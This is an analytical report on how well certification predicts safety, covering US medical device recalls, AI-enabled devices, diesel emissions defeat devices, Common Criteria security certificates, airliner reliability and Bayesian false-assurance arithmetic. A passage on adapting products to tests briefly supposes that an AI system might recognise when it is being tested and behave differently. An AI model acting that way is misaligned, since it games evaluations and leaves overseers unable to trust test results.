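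Devices that went through the stricter process therefore had the worse record. Earlier studies had found the opposite, mostly because they counted recalls without counting devices properly. One reported that 71% of high-risk recalls involved devices cleared by equivalence, but about 99% of the devices in Dubin's study were cleared that way. Another found a class I recall rate of only 0.45% among nearly 6,000 approved devices, but Dubin and colleagues suspect it counted each approved modification as a new device.

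Premarket approval receives the most dangerous devices, and the FDA more often requires further studies of them, which may uncover more faults. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that clinical trials are useless. Comparing the two processes would require knowing how many unsafe devices each turned away.

Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, followed 193 devices that received premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. According to Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, 68 of them (35.2%) had a serious recall by July 2025, and 20 (10.4%) had a class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials had typically lasted six to nine months. About 72% of the recalls had causes that predated approval. If the same was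 true of 72% of the 68 recalled devices, about a quarter of all 193 had a serious fault when the FDA approved them.

A class I recall is the closest match to false assurance, because the device as sold could well have caused serious harm. It doesn't always show that the FDA should have refused the device, since a repair may be enough to keep it in use.

Clearance by equivalence can also let a flaw pass from one device to the next, because the older device that a maker cites, called the predicate, may itself be flawed. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, equivalence shows only that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate.

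US rules allow a maker to cite a predicate that has had a class I recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers 156 cleared devices with class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Researchers traced the predicates of 127, and 56 of those devices (44%) had cited one with a class I recall. Because that figure covers only devices that failed, the researchers also compared devices that had recalled predicates with similar devices that did not, and found the first group 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall later (plausible range 3.6 to 11.4). If the usual risk is 0.8%, as in Dubin's study, the risk for devices with recalled predicates would be about 5%. Some of the difference may arise because certain types of device are prone to recalls whoever makes them.

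### Devices that use AI

Most AI-enabled medical devices help doctors read scans, and nearly all reach the US market by showing equivalence to an existing device, which does not require testing on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 such devices (6.3%) by November 2024. That is lower than the 10.7% for all cleared devices, but many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to be recalled. Allowing for this, the paper estimated that 3.4% are recalled within a year and 8.2% within five years.

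They also report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for cleared devices in general, and suggest that the clearance process may miss early failures. Right-censoring could explain much of that difference. If every AI device had been cleared a year ago, all of the recalls would have come within a year, however reliable the devices were.

The evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 43 of them, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

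But Ren and colleagues also found that companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjusting for this and other differences, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could be zero. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their larger effect.

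Software may also look more reliable than it is. Companies can fix it with updates they don't label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues didn't count. If a program misses slightly more tumours than it should, the problem could also go unnoticed for years, as it could with a drug that causes a few extra heart attacks.

### Diesel cars

In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while it was running. The company admitted this within weeks. About 8.5 million of the cars were in Europe.

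Other manufacturers' cars also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, had tested diesel cars on the road a year earlier. ICCT (2014) reported that the cleanest car emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful pollutants, at the legal limit, while the worst emitted 25.4 times as much. Earlier limits had already failed to reduce real emissions much. According to OECD's *Real World Vehicle Emissions*, these barely changed between the Euro 1 and Euro 5 standards, although Europe cut its NOx limit for cars to a fifth.

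After the scandal, *Road Tested* combined measurements of 541 diesel cars from 145 popular European models. On the road, Euro 5 cars emitted on average 4.1 times their limit, and cars approved under the stricter Euro 6 standard emitted 4.5 times theirs, ICCT reports. Only 10% of the Euro 6 cars would have met the limit. Volkswagen's Euro 6 cars averaged less than twice the limit, according to ICCT, while some Opel and Renault-Nissan cars were among the worst. These results show that excess emissions were normal for the industry, but they don't clear Volkswagen, since much of its rigged European fleet was older.

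The fullest count comes from Meyer, Bernard and colleagues (2023), who re-examined tests that governments ran after the scandal in *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars*. Of 219 models approved under Euro 5 or the early version of Euro 6, 209 had "suspicious" emissions in at least one test. More than 150, or nearly 70%, had "extreme" emissions, which for most tests meant at least three or four times the limit. Meyer and colleagues conclude that cars with extreme emissions almost certainly had a defeat device, a feature that weakens emission controls in conditions where they should work.

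These counts are somewhat harsh. One bad result was enough to count against a model, so models with more tests had more chances to fail. The ICCT also set some of its thresholds lower than the European Commission's scientists did. But about 42% of the 1,400 individual government tests under controlled conditions produced extreme results, so a few unlucky runs can't explain the problem.

Most of these cars did not need software that recognised the test. Many manufacturers instead reduced the emission controls when the air was too cold or too warm, which they said protected the engine. In one arrangement, the controls worked fully only between 15°C and 33°C, though much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. Manufacturers openly described similar strategies in 66 models, and regulators mostly accepted their explanation.

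Whether those approvals were false assurances depends on how one reads the law. The cars passed the approval test, which measured emissions in a laboratory. But EU law also banned defeat devices, except to protect the engine. In rulings from 2020 and 2022, the EU's highest court decided that this exception did not cover wear or clogging, or any device that operated for most of the year in normal driving. On that reading, many of the approvals were false from the start. A manufacturer could reply that regulators had accepted its reading at the time. The dispute is partly about the standard, but the court was interpreting a law that already applied when the manufacturers sold the cars.

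Diesel trucks did much better than diesel cars. Just Auto's *Cars emit more NOx than trucks and buses* reports that trucks approved under Euro VI, the equivalent standard, did not systematically emit much more on the road than their certificates allowed. Muncrief (2017) argues that differences in the certification rules partly explain why. Petrol cars were also much closer to their limits than diesel cars. Down To Earth's *No new diesel cars meet EU NOx emission standards* describes a study of 700,000 cars in which even the worst petrol models emitted no more than 1.5 times the limit.

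Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that cars approved this way emit substantially less NOx. In tests by the German motoring club ADAC, recent diesel models exceeded the limit only after a cold start at -7°C.

### Security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging the security of products such as operating systems, smartcards and network equipment. The maker lists what the product is supposed to protect against, often using a standard template. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how these evaluations fail, an accredited laboratory then checks the product against the listed requirements, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work before the certificate is issued. More than thirty countries recognise the result. One certified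 device for entering bank PINs was still defeated by an attack that involved cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, wrote a program to match 5,356 certificates with the US government's database of publicly known vulnerabilities. It found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, or 6.8%. The certificates date from about 2000 onwards, so some products had more than twenty years to fail and others had very little time.

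That rate is probably too low, because the program could match only 684 of the certificates to any product in the database's catalogue. The rate among those 684 was 53%, but that is probably too high, because products often enter the catalogue when somebody reports a flaw. The true share lies between the two, and this method can't narrow the range much.

For smartcards, the database is nearly useless because the industry seldom reports flaws there. The program found only 23 smartcards with a known vulnerability, and 16 of those had the same one, ROCA. It was a flaw in how Infineon chips generated encryption keys, and it let an attacker work out a card's private key. Janovsky and colleagues started from two products named in a 2017 warning about ROCA, followed the references between certificates, and found more than 100 certificates that cited the same chips.

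Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens could use to vote online, were also vulnerable, but they didn't appear in that search because they used a different certified chip with the same faulty code. The Estonian government learned of the problem only weeks before a local election.

A vulnerability doesn't always make a certificate false. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. Makers may have fixed some of these by then, and the program could have missed the fixes because it compared only the main parts of version numbers. But at least one maker took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public beforehand.

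Other flaws fall outside what the certificate covers. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 official updates to certificates of vulnerable products and found claims in several that a flaw was out of scope, based on analyses the public can't see. The scope can be very narrow. Microsoft obtained a certificate for a version of Windows on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, an assumption that holds for few computers on the internet. Such a certificate may be correct but still mislead a buyer who reads only the product's name.

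Higher grades of certificate seem to provide some extra protection. Products with higher grades had less severe vulnerabilities, though hardly fewer. These products may also differ in other ways, so the extra scrutiny may not have caused the improvement.

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, wrote out the argument by which meeting the Common Criteria is supposed to show that software is secure, and then looked for gaps. They found 121 problems. Some were only vague wording, but others were failures to require evidence that would have substantially increased confidence in the software.

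### When certification does badly

Certification failures seem to depend more on what paying the assessor lets the maker control than on the payment itself, which critics often blame. Companies pay for their own bond ratings, and the good record of those ratings suggests that payment alone is a poor explanation. In Europe, carmakers tested their own cars or hired firms to do it, chose which cars to test and ran them under narrow conditions. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency carried out its own investigations and published guidance on defeat devices.

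Adapting products to the test probably did more damage. A pill works the same way in a trial as in a patient's home, although a company can choose who takes part in the trial. But a car can contain software that makes it behave differently in the laboratory, and an AI system might also recognise when it is being tested. Even without such software, manufacturers can gradually learn to do well on a fixed test. According to *Road Tested*, earlier research found that the gap between official and real carbon dioxide emissions from cars grew from less than 10% in 2001 to 42% in 2015.

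Trucks did much better under different rules, and so did cars approved after 2017. Both results support this explanation but don't prove it, because better exhaust technology and fear of another scandal probably also helped after 2017.

Security products have the further problem that attackers look for their faults. A payment terminal might have a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in ten billion transactions. It would probably complete a billion transactions without a failure, which by the rule of three would seem to show that the fault occurs at most three times per billion uses. But a thief who learns how to trigger the fault can do so as often as they like. A record of safe use is therefore much weaker evidence when somebody is trying to cause a failure.

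People who look for faults can also help the certifier if they report what they find. Independent road tests exposed the diesel problem, and Mooghali and colleagues found that serious recalls were more common among devices with a required post-approval study (40%) than among those without one (22.6%). As with the cancer drugs, closer scrutiny probably explains some of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

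Failures that take a long time to appear make all these problems worse. Investigators start work within days of an airliner crash, but nobody can trace a particular death to one car's exhaust. Between 2009 and 2019, Europeans bought about 53 million diesel cars approved under Euro 5 and Euro 6, and many were on the road before regulators acted.

Certification can have a poor record even when no one cheats or attacks the product. This happens with medical devices because high-risk ones often stay in the body far longer than their trials lasted.

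The table groups the rates by what counts as a failure, because the definition can affect the rate more than the product does. For devices cleared by equivalence, counting every recall instead of only class I recalls raises the rate about fourteenfold.

| What counts as failure | Products | Number certified | Number failed | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I recall | US devices cleared by equivalence, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 216 (0.8%) | 2–12 years |
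| Class I recall | US devices with premarket approval, 2008–2017 | 310 | 16 (5.2%) | 2–12 years |
| Class I recall | High-risk US treatment devices, 2014–2023 | 193 | 20 (10.4%) | about 1.5–11.5 years |
| Serious recall | High-risk US treatment devices, 2014–2023 | 193 | 68 (35.2%) | about 1.5–11.5 years |
| Any recall | US devices cleared by equivalence, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 2–12 years |
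| Any recall | US devices with premarket approval, 2008–2017 | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 2–12 years |
| Any recall | US AI-enabled devices | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | varies, to November 2024 |
| "Extreme" NOx in at least one government test | European diesel models, Euro 5 and early Euro 6 | 219 (models tested) | over 150 (nearly 70%) | varies, tests after the 2015 scandal |
| Publicly known vulnerability, from before or after certification | Common Criteria products | 5,356 | 362 (6.8%) | varies, from about 2000 to 2023 |

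## How much of the good record is owed to certification itself?

Airliners hardly ever crash because of a design fault, and only a few percent of approved drugs leave the market for safety reasons. Defenders of certification often take such figures as proof that it works. Their argument needs three steps:

1. Certified products rarely do serious harm.
2. Without certification, they would have done more.
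3. So certification prevents harm.

The figures support only the first step. The imaginary certifier who signed every application without reading it also had a record of 99% sound certificates, but had prevented nothing.

### Careful firms get certificates

Graydon and Holloway of NASA call the argument from history "unconvincing" in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Their paper grew out of a 2014 workshop on standards for safety-critical software, such as aviation's DO-178. They argue that relying on software because it meets a standard whose value nobody has tested is an experiment, and an unplanned one because nobody has decided what data to collect.

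One objection is that something else could explain both the certificate and the safety. Suppose 1% of careful firms' products have a dangerous fault, compared with 20% of careless firms' products. If all the careful firms meet the standard and none of the careless ones do, the products that meet it will be 20 times less likely to have a dangerous fault, even if the standard never changed how anyone worked. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

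Nobody has measured how closely conformity correlates with safety. Many systems have seen too little use to reveal very rare failures, the standards have changed, and some assessors are reportedly lenient. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thinks it is infeasible to link standards to accident rates because the engineers' skill, their managers and their tools also matter. A standard that worked for older systems might also not work for new ones. Graydon and Holloway mention more complex processors, networked systems and greater autonomy as possible reasons.

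It also isn't obvious what a standard has to do to count as working. Graydon and Holloway sorted the workshop's answers into four groups:

- Meeting the standard limits how uncertain people should be about a claim, such as that the software won't endanger the aircraft.
- Developers who follow it make certain known mistakes less often, or catch more of them.
- It makes developers more competent, by teaching good practice or by keeping out firms that lack it.
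- It gives certifiers leverage, because a developer who needs their approval may agree to a safer design.

Graydon and Holloway say that too little is known to tell whether any standard limits uncertainty, although people who trust a certificate usually assume that it does. Preventing known mistakes helps only to the extent that new systems resemble old ones. The effects on competence and leverage could be large but leave little evidence, because refusals don't include careless firms that never apply or bad designs that assessors persuade companies to drop. So a certifier that refuses almost no applications may still be doing a lot of good.

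McDermid suggests a more modest test. Many standards set stricter levels for more dangerous functions, so researchers could check whether the stricter levels leave less doubt about the software. Experts could first assess this on paper, and researchers could later run experiments with students or use companies' own data. He suspects that some standards would fail. Passing would not prove that a standard works, since it might still lack something that nobody has thought to require.

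### How airliners became so reliable

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, offers a different explanation for aviation's record. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) argues that it should be impossible to build a machine as reliable as an airliner, because engineering tests and models can't capture everything that will happen to it. He sets out to explain why airliners seem to be that reliable anyway.

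Testing alone can't show that a system fails only once in a billion hours. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes how engineers try to solve this problem by installing duplicates and multiplying the probabilities of failure. Suppose a sensor fails once in 32,000 hours. If a second, identical sensor fails independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A laboratory can check the rate for a single sensor because, by the rule of three, the test needs only 96,000 hours without a failure, or 100 sensors running for 40 days.

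The calculation doesn't hold if the sensors can fail for the same reason. If just 1% of failures affect both sensors at once, perhaps because ice blocks them both, the pair will fail about once in 3 million hours, which is over 300 times too often. An engineer could test whether shared failures are rarer than that, but the test would take the billions of hours that the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

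Tests also have to resemble real use, and experts disagree about whether they do. The FAA checks that an engine can survive swallowing birds by firing freshly killed ones into it from a cannon. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, reports that the birds travel at 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA says a faster bird would stress the blades less, but the airline pilots' association doubts it. This dispute is about one setting of one test, and certifying an airliner involves a great many tests.

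Such doubts matter little for a machine that may fail once in 10,000 hours. But each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to foresee events ten times as rare. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls this the "march of nines", after the steps from 99.99% reliability to 99.999% and beyond.

The FAA's predictions have nevertheless proved accurate for most modern airliners, which have flown long enough for people to check. Downer thinks this is because the FAA relies on the record of earlier aircraft more than it admits. In his account, it reviews how earlier designs performed, judges that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable. He calls the process "actuarial more than it is predictive". In the same way, an insurer sets a new driver's premium from the accidents of similar drivers.

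This only works if designs change slowly. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and new composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised to save fuel. Stable designs also keep the lessons of accidents useful, since many would not apply to an entirely new design. The Comet disasters revealed that cracks formed at the corners of its windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

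In a review of a book on airline safety, Downer writes that commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year, but IATA counted 8 in 2025. The United States had passed its first federal aviation safety law in 1926, so a law and a regulator were clearly not enough to make flying safe.

### What this predicts for new technologies

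If Downer is right, nobody can know the failure rate of a new kind of machine as precisely as its assessors claim, and the real rate will probably be higher than they calculate.

Downer offers Concorde as an example. It broke with most conventions of airliner design and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, or 20 per million. Airbus gives 1.11 per million for second-generation jets such as the Boeing 727. Downer concludes that regulators should have refused to approve Concorde because its design was too unprecedented. But one crash is weak evidence, because an aircraft with a true rate of 1.11 per million would have about a 5% chance of at least one fatal crash in 50,000 flights. Concorde was probably more dangerous than other jets, but it may also have been unlucky.

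The groundings of other airliners give his theory some support. The Comet was the first jet airliner, and the 787 had a type of battery that was new to airliners. But the MD-11 and the 737 MAX were derived from well-proven designs. The MAX isn't quite a counterexample, because the older 737s earned their good record without MCAS, but it shows how hard the theory is to use in advance. Downer points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but can never define that term perfectly.

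Downer worries more about nuclear reactors than aircraft. The world had only about 400 reactors in 2011, they came in many designs, and builders adapted each one to its site. If all 400 had run since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated about 22,000 reactor-years. Even with no accidents, the rule of three could rule out only rates above about one accident in 7,000 reactor-years, and Downer says a perfect record would still fall short of the regulator's requirement by a factor of ten. The real record includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Reactor regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which he thinks aviation regulators only appear to do.

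Downer's argument is strongest against precise reliability figures, but engineers can protect people from faults that nobody has predicted. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients from software faults without anyone needing to know how often those faults occurred. A certifier who insists on such protection makes a new machine safer, even without being able to say how safe it is. The protection has to be independent of the fault, though, and engineers can get that wrong too.

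### What the certifier contributes

By 1993, manufacturers' own employees were doing 90% to 95% of the FAA's regulatory work, according to a GAO report that Downer cites. These designated engineers outnumbered the agency's certification staff by about 3 to 1 in 1980 and 11 to 1 in 1992. The FAA delegated nearly everything for the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff didn't know the system well enough to say how to test it.

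Downer thinks some arrangement like this is unavoidable, because only people who work on an aircraft every day know it well enough to judge it. The FAA can still judge those people, because it chooses and oversees them, hears what other engineers say about them and may notice when respected colleagues doubt a design. But if certification depends on trust in a company's engineers, it can't be much better than the company.

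A company can also get worse after the FAA has certified its aircraft. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Early reports suggested that Boeing or a contractor had failed to secure it. Downer found this mistake more worrying than a subtle fault, because fastening bolts is about the easiest part of building a safe aircraft. He warns against drawing large conclusions from one event, but he thinks a company that gets the bolts wrong is unlikely to make the expensive, hard-to-justify choices that keep aircraft safe over decades. The type certificate offered no protection against this mistake, because it depends on the maker building the aircraft to the approved design.

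Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. After a series of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, TWA ran full-page advertisements saying it owned none, and other airlines cancelled their options to buy the aircraft. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Fear of such losses might have made airliners quite safe without the FAA. But that fear works only when customers can see the harm and trace it to the product, which they can't do with diesel fumes or with a drug that causes a few extra heart attacks. Certification therefore probably matters most where harm is hard to see, although its record is also hardest to check there.

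Nor can one neatly separate certification from the causes that Downer credits. Certifiers make companies produce evidence before a sale, when a company with an impatient sales department might prefer not to look. They also make learning compulsory. One of the FAA's airworthiness directives binds every US airline that flies the type, including airlines that have had no trouble, whereas hospitals did not even have to report accidents with the Therac-25. Even the stability of designs probably owes something to the rules, because amending an old type certificate is easier than getting a new one. (The same incentive may have encouraged Boeing to keep stretching a design from the 1960s.)

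### Comparisons with and without certification

To separate the effect of certification from how careful the firms that seek it are, one must compare certified products or firms with similar uncertified ones. Workplace safety allows such a comparison because companies could choose whether to adopt OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work. An outside body certified those that did.

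*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared certified and uncertified workplaces in the United States, using certification companies' records and government injury data. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than similar ones that didn't, and their numbers fell further after certification. BSI, which sells such certification, puts the fall at 20% compared with matched workplaces. Certification therefore attracted workplaces that were already safer, and it also seems to have made them somewhat safer.

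Other results are mixed. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved after certification at 211 US-listed manufacturers. But sales growth, productivity and profits improved too, so some of these firms may simply have been getting better run. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely associated with fewer accidents, and it was more common in industries with worse accident records. Safety improved at only one of three certified companies in Iran. A standard for managing a factory is also very different from a test of a drug or an aircraft, so a 20% effect can't be assumed to apply to them.

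Europe long accepted less clinical evidence for high-risk medical devices than the FDA did. The 2025 *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that devices approved in Europe first were more likely to have safety alerts and recalls later. Stricter American rules may explain this, but companies may also have taken their riskier devices to Europe first.

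The difference could also understate what the American rules achieved. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, one of the researchers behind this comparison thought that European doctors were waiting for American trial results before recommending devices. If so, evidence that the FDA required also protected patients in Europe.

The best evidence would come from products that one certifier refused but that were sold elsewhere. Thalidomide is the clearest example, and medical devices might provide more. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) looked at 27 heart and blood-vessel devices newly certified in Europe and found that only 7 also had US approval. Researchers could follow the other 20 in European hospitals to see whether American patients had missed a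 benefit or avoided harm. They would first have to find out which ones the FDA had turned down, since some makers may never have applied.

Few studies have measured how well certification works. *Medical Device Regulation*, a 2012 commentary, reports that an extensive search found only 20 studies of how well device approval worked in the United States and Europe. Canada's steady rate of drug withdrawals can't show whether its drug reviews got better or worse.

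Comparing countries with different oversight gives only limited evidence about the effect of airliner certificates. Downer notes that aircraft under the FAA's direct supervision have compared well with those operated elsewhere. But airlines around the world fly many of the same certified types, so the difference probably comes more from maintenance, training and supervision than from the design approval. Of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 with a known cause, human error caused 71.7% and failures of the aircraft's design or systems caused 12.5%, so even a flawless type certificate could have directly prevented only about an eighth of them.

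European diesel cars come closest to showing the effect of a change in certification, because mostly the same companies built them before and after the road test was introduced in 2017. The new test probably caused much, but not all, of the fall in emissions.

### The first certificate and the corrected product

The evidence for certification combined with use, reporting and correction is stronger than the evidence for the first certificate alone. The 737 MAX illustrates the difference. Its two fatal crashes and Boeing's figure of 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures imply about 7.4 million departures by the end of 2025. Roughly 6.9 million came after the aircraft returned to service, with no further fatal hull losses. By the rule of three, the corrected version's rate is probably below 0.4 per million, about a tenth of the original version's rate.

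The FAA approved both versions of the 737 MAX. By the second approval, it had two accident investigations and an international review to work from, and pilots knew about MCAS. Some of the improvement came from that knowledge, which the FAA didn't have in 2017, rather than from new software.

Nobody knows how often regulators stop a dangerous product at the first attempt, as the FDA did with thalidomide. A certifier judging an airliner that closely resembles its predecessors can also draw on millions of earlier flights, but for the first product of a new kind it has only tests, models and its opinion of the builders.

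## How should past failure rates change trust in a new certificate?

If 4% of the products a regulator approved later proved unsafe, then 4% is often the best available estimate of the chance that its next approval is unsafe too. This estimate assumes that the new product came from similar makers and went through equally effective checks.

### What the old rate is made of

The false assurance rate depends on three numbers:

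- s, the share of candidates that are safe before anyone checks them
- a, the share of safe candidates that the certifier passes
- f, the false pass rate, or the share of unsafe candidates that it passes

A fraction s × a of all candidates are safe and get a certificate, and a fraction (1 − s) × f are unsafe and get one anyway. So

P(unsafe | certified) = (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + sa].

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is the certificate.

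If 700 of 1,000 candidates are safe, and the certifier passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, it issues 665 sound certificates and 60 unsound ones. The false assurance rate is then 60/725, or about 8%. The table shows how this rate changes with the inputs.

| Situation | Candidates that are safe | Safe ones that pass | Unsafe ones that pass | False assurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
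| Starting case | 70% | 95% | 20% | 8% |
| Worse candidates | 20% | 95% | 20% | 46% |
| Makers tune products to the test | 70% | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 20% | 95% | 60% | 72% |

The certifier with worse candidates is exactly as good at its job as the one in the starting case. In both cases, a certificate multiplies the odds that a product is unsafe by f/a, or about 0.21, which cuts them almost fivefold. The odds fall from 0.43 (3 to 7) to 0.09 in the starting case and from 4 to about 0.84 with worse candidates. The final odds are higher with worse candidates only because the initial odds were. When makers tune their products to the test, the certificate cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

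The share of candidates that are unsafe can rise when a technology is new and few firms know how to build it safely. The false pass rate can rise without any change to the test, as it did when carmakers adapted diesel cars to laboratory testing. It can also rise if makers can go to another assessor after a rejection. If an unsafe product has a 20% chance of passing with each of three independent assessors and needs only one approval, its chance of getting a certificate is 49%. In the starting case, this would raise the false assurance rate from 8% to 17%.

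The share of safe products that pass matters less. If the certifier passed every safe candidate, the rate would fall only from 8.3% to 7.9%. Halving the share of safe candidates that pass would raise the rate from 8.3% to about 15%.

Certifiers with the same false assurance rate can differ in how strict they are. Suppose two certifiers each pass 95% of safe candidates and have a false assurance rate of 4%. One could work in an industry where 90% of candidates are safe and pass 36% of the unsafe ones, while the other works in an industry where only half are safe and passes 4% of the unsafe ones. If both kept these pass rates for a new kind of product, with only 20% of candidates safe, the lenient certifier would have a false assurance rate of 60% and the strict one a rate of 14%.

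A certifier's refusal rate is a clue to how strict it is, because the lenient certifier would have passed 89% of its applicants and the strict one 49%. But a certifier may refuse many products because it is too fussy, or few because weak firms expect to be refused and don't apply. A government could measure the false pass rate more directly by secretly submitting products with known faults, although this would not measure how often certifiers miss faults that nobody has thought of.

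An old failure rate applies to a new product only if all three inputs stay the same or their changes cancel out. A certifier's long experience is evidence that it still passes safe products and catches unsafe ones at the same rates, but it is much weaker evidence about the quality of the next batch of candidates.

### How safe use adds confidence

Once people start using a certified product, they have evidence about that product and not just its class. The rule of three measures how much a record without failures shows to someone who has no other evidence, but a certifier has also examined the design.

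Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combined the two kinds of evidence for aircraft software. They pointed out that software checks mostly consist of reading requirements and code, which can't directly measure how often a program fails. What the checks can provide is confidence that the software contains no fault capable of causing a failure of the kind in question. If p_nf is the probability that it has no such fault, and p_F is the probability of failure per use if it has one, the chance of getting through n independent uses without a failure is

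p(survive n uses) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F)^n.

The first term covers software without a fault, which never fails however long people use it. The second covers faulty software that, by chance, has not failed yet.

Suppose p_nf, the probability that the software has no fault, is 0.95, and a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 uses. Over 10,000 uses, the faulty version has about a 37% chance of not failing, so the overall chance of no failure is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.37, or about 0.97. Over a million uses, a faulty version would almost certainly fail, but the overall chance of no failure stays at about 0.95. This floor makes the idea attractive because it holds for any number of flights, while a few hundred test flights can't show that software will survive the lifetime of a fleet. Rushby and colleagues noted that the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights.

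Each use without a failure also makes it more likely that the software has no fault, because faulty software would sometimes have failed by then. In the same example:

| Uses so far without a failure | Chance that there is no fault | Chance of getting through the next 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 20,000 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.96% | 99.98% |

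These figures depend on p_F, the rate at which an undiscovered fault would cause failures, and nobody knows that rate. If the fault caused one failure in a million uses, 10,000 failure-free uses would raise the chance of a fault-free product only from 95% to 95.05%. Rushby and colleagues therefore used the value of p_F that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the same worst case to decide how quickly a company should expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If p_nf is 0.9 and a product has completed 1,000 uses without a failure, its chance of getting through the next 5,000 is at least 94%. In the worst case, a fault causes a failure about once in 2,700 uses. Such a fault has a 69% chance of causing no failures in the first 1,000 uses and an 84% chance of causing at least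 one in the next 5,000. This rate is the worst because a more frequent fault would probably have shown up already, while a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer.

Confidence can then grow in stages. After 1,000 clean flights, a manufacturer has reason to allow another 5,000, after 6,000 another 30,000, and so on. Seven such stages would exceed the A320's 62 million flights. The risk in each stage could be as high as 6%, but the chance of ever having a failure of this kind can't exceed 10%, because there was a 90% chance at the start that no fault existed.

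Rushby and colleagues think regulators work in a similar way. When the FAA certifies a new airliner, it needs confidence in the first six months or so of operation, when only a few aircraft are flying. By the time the fleet has grown, those months of flying count as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also explain the good record of certified aircraft by confidence held before testing. But Bishop and colleagues calculated that if a company adds vehicles at a steady rate, a year without accidents supports only about another year and a half of operation, compared with five more years for a fleet of constant size.

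The more use a prediction covers, the more it depends on confidence held before the product was used. This table, adapted from their results, shows how high p_nf must be for a given chance of no failure.

| Future use, compared with past use | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
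| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Someone who wants 99% confidence that a system will not fail in a hundred times as much use as it has had so far must be 99% confident before counting its clean record, because that record adds almost nothing.

Prior confidence can also reduce the testing needed to prove a failure rate, but the testing remains difficult. Bishop and colleagues report that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than the average American driver. If there were already 90% confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver, they would need to drive 69 million.

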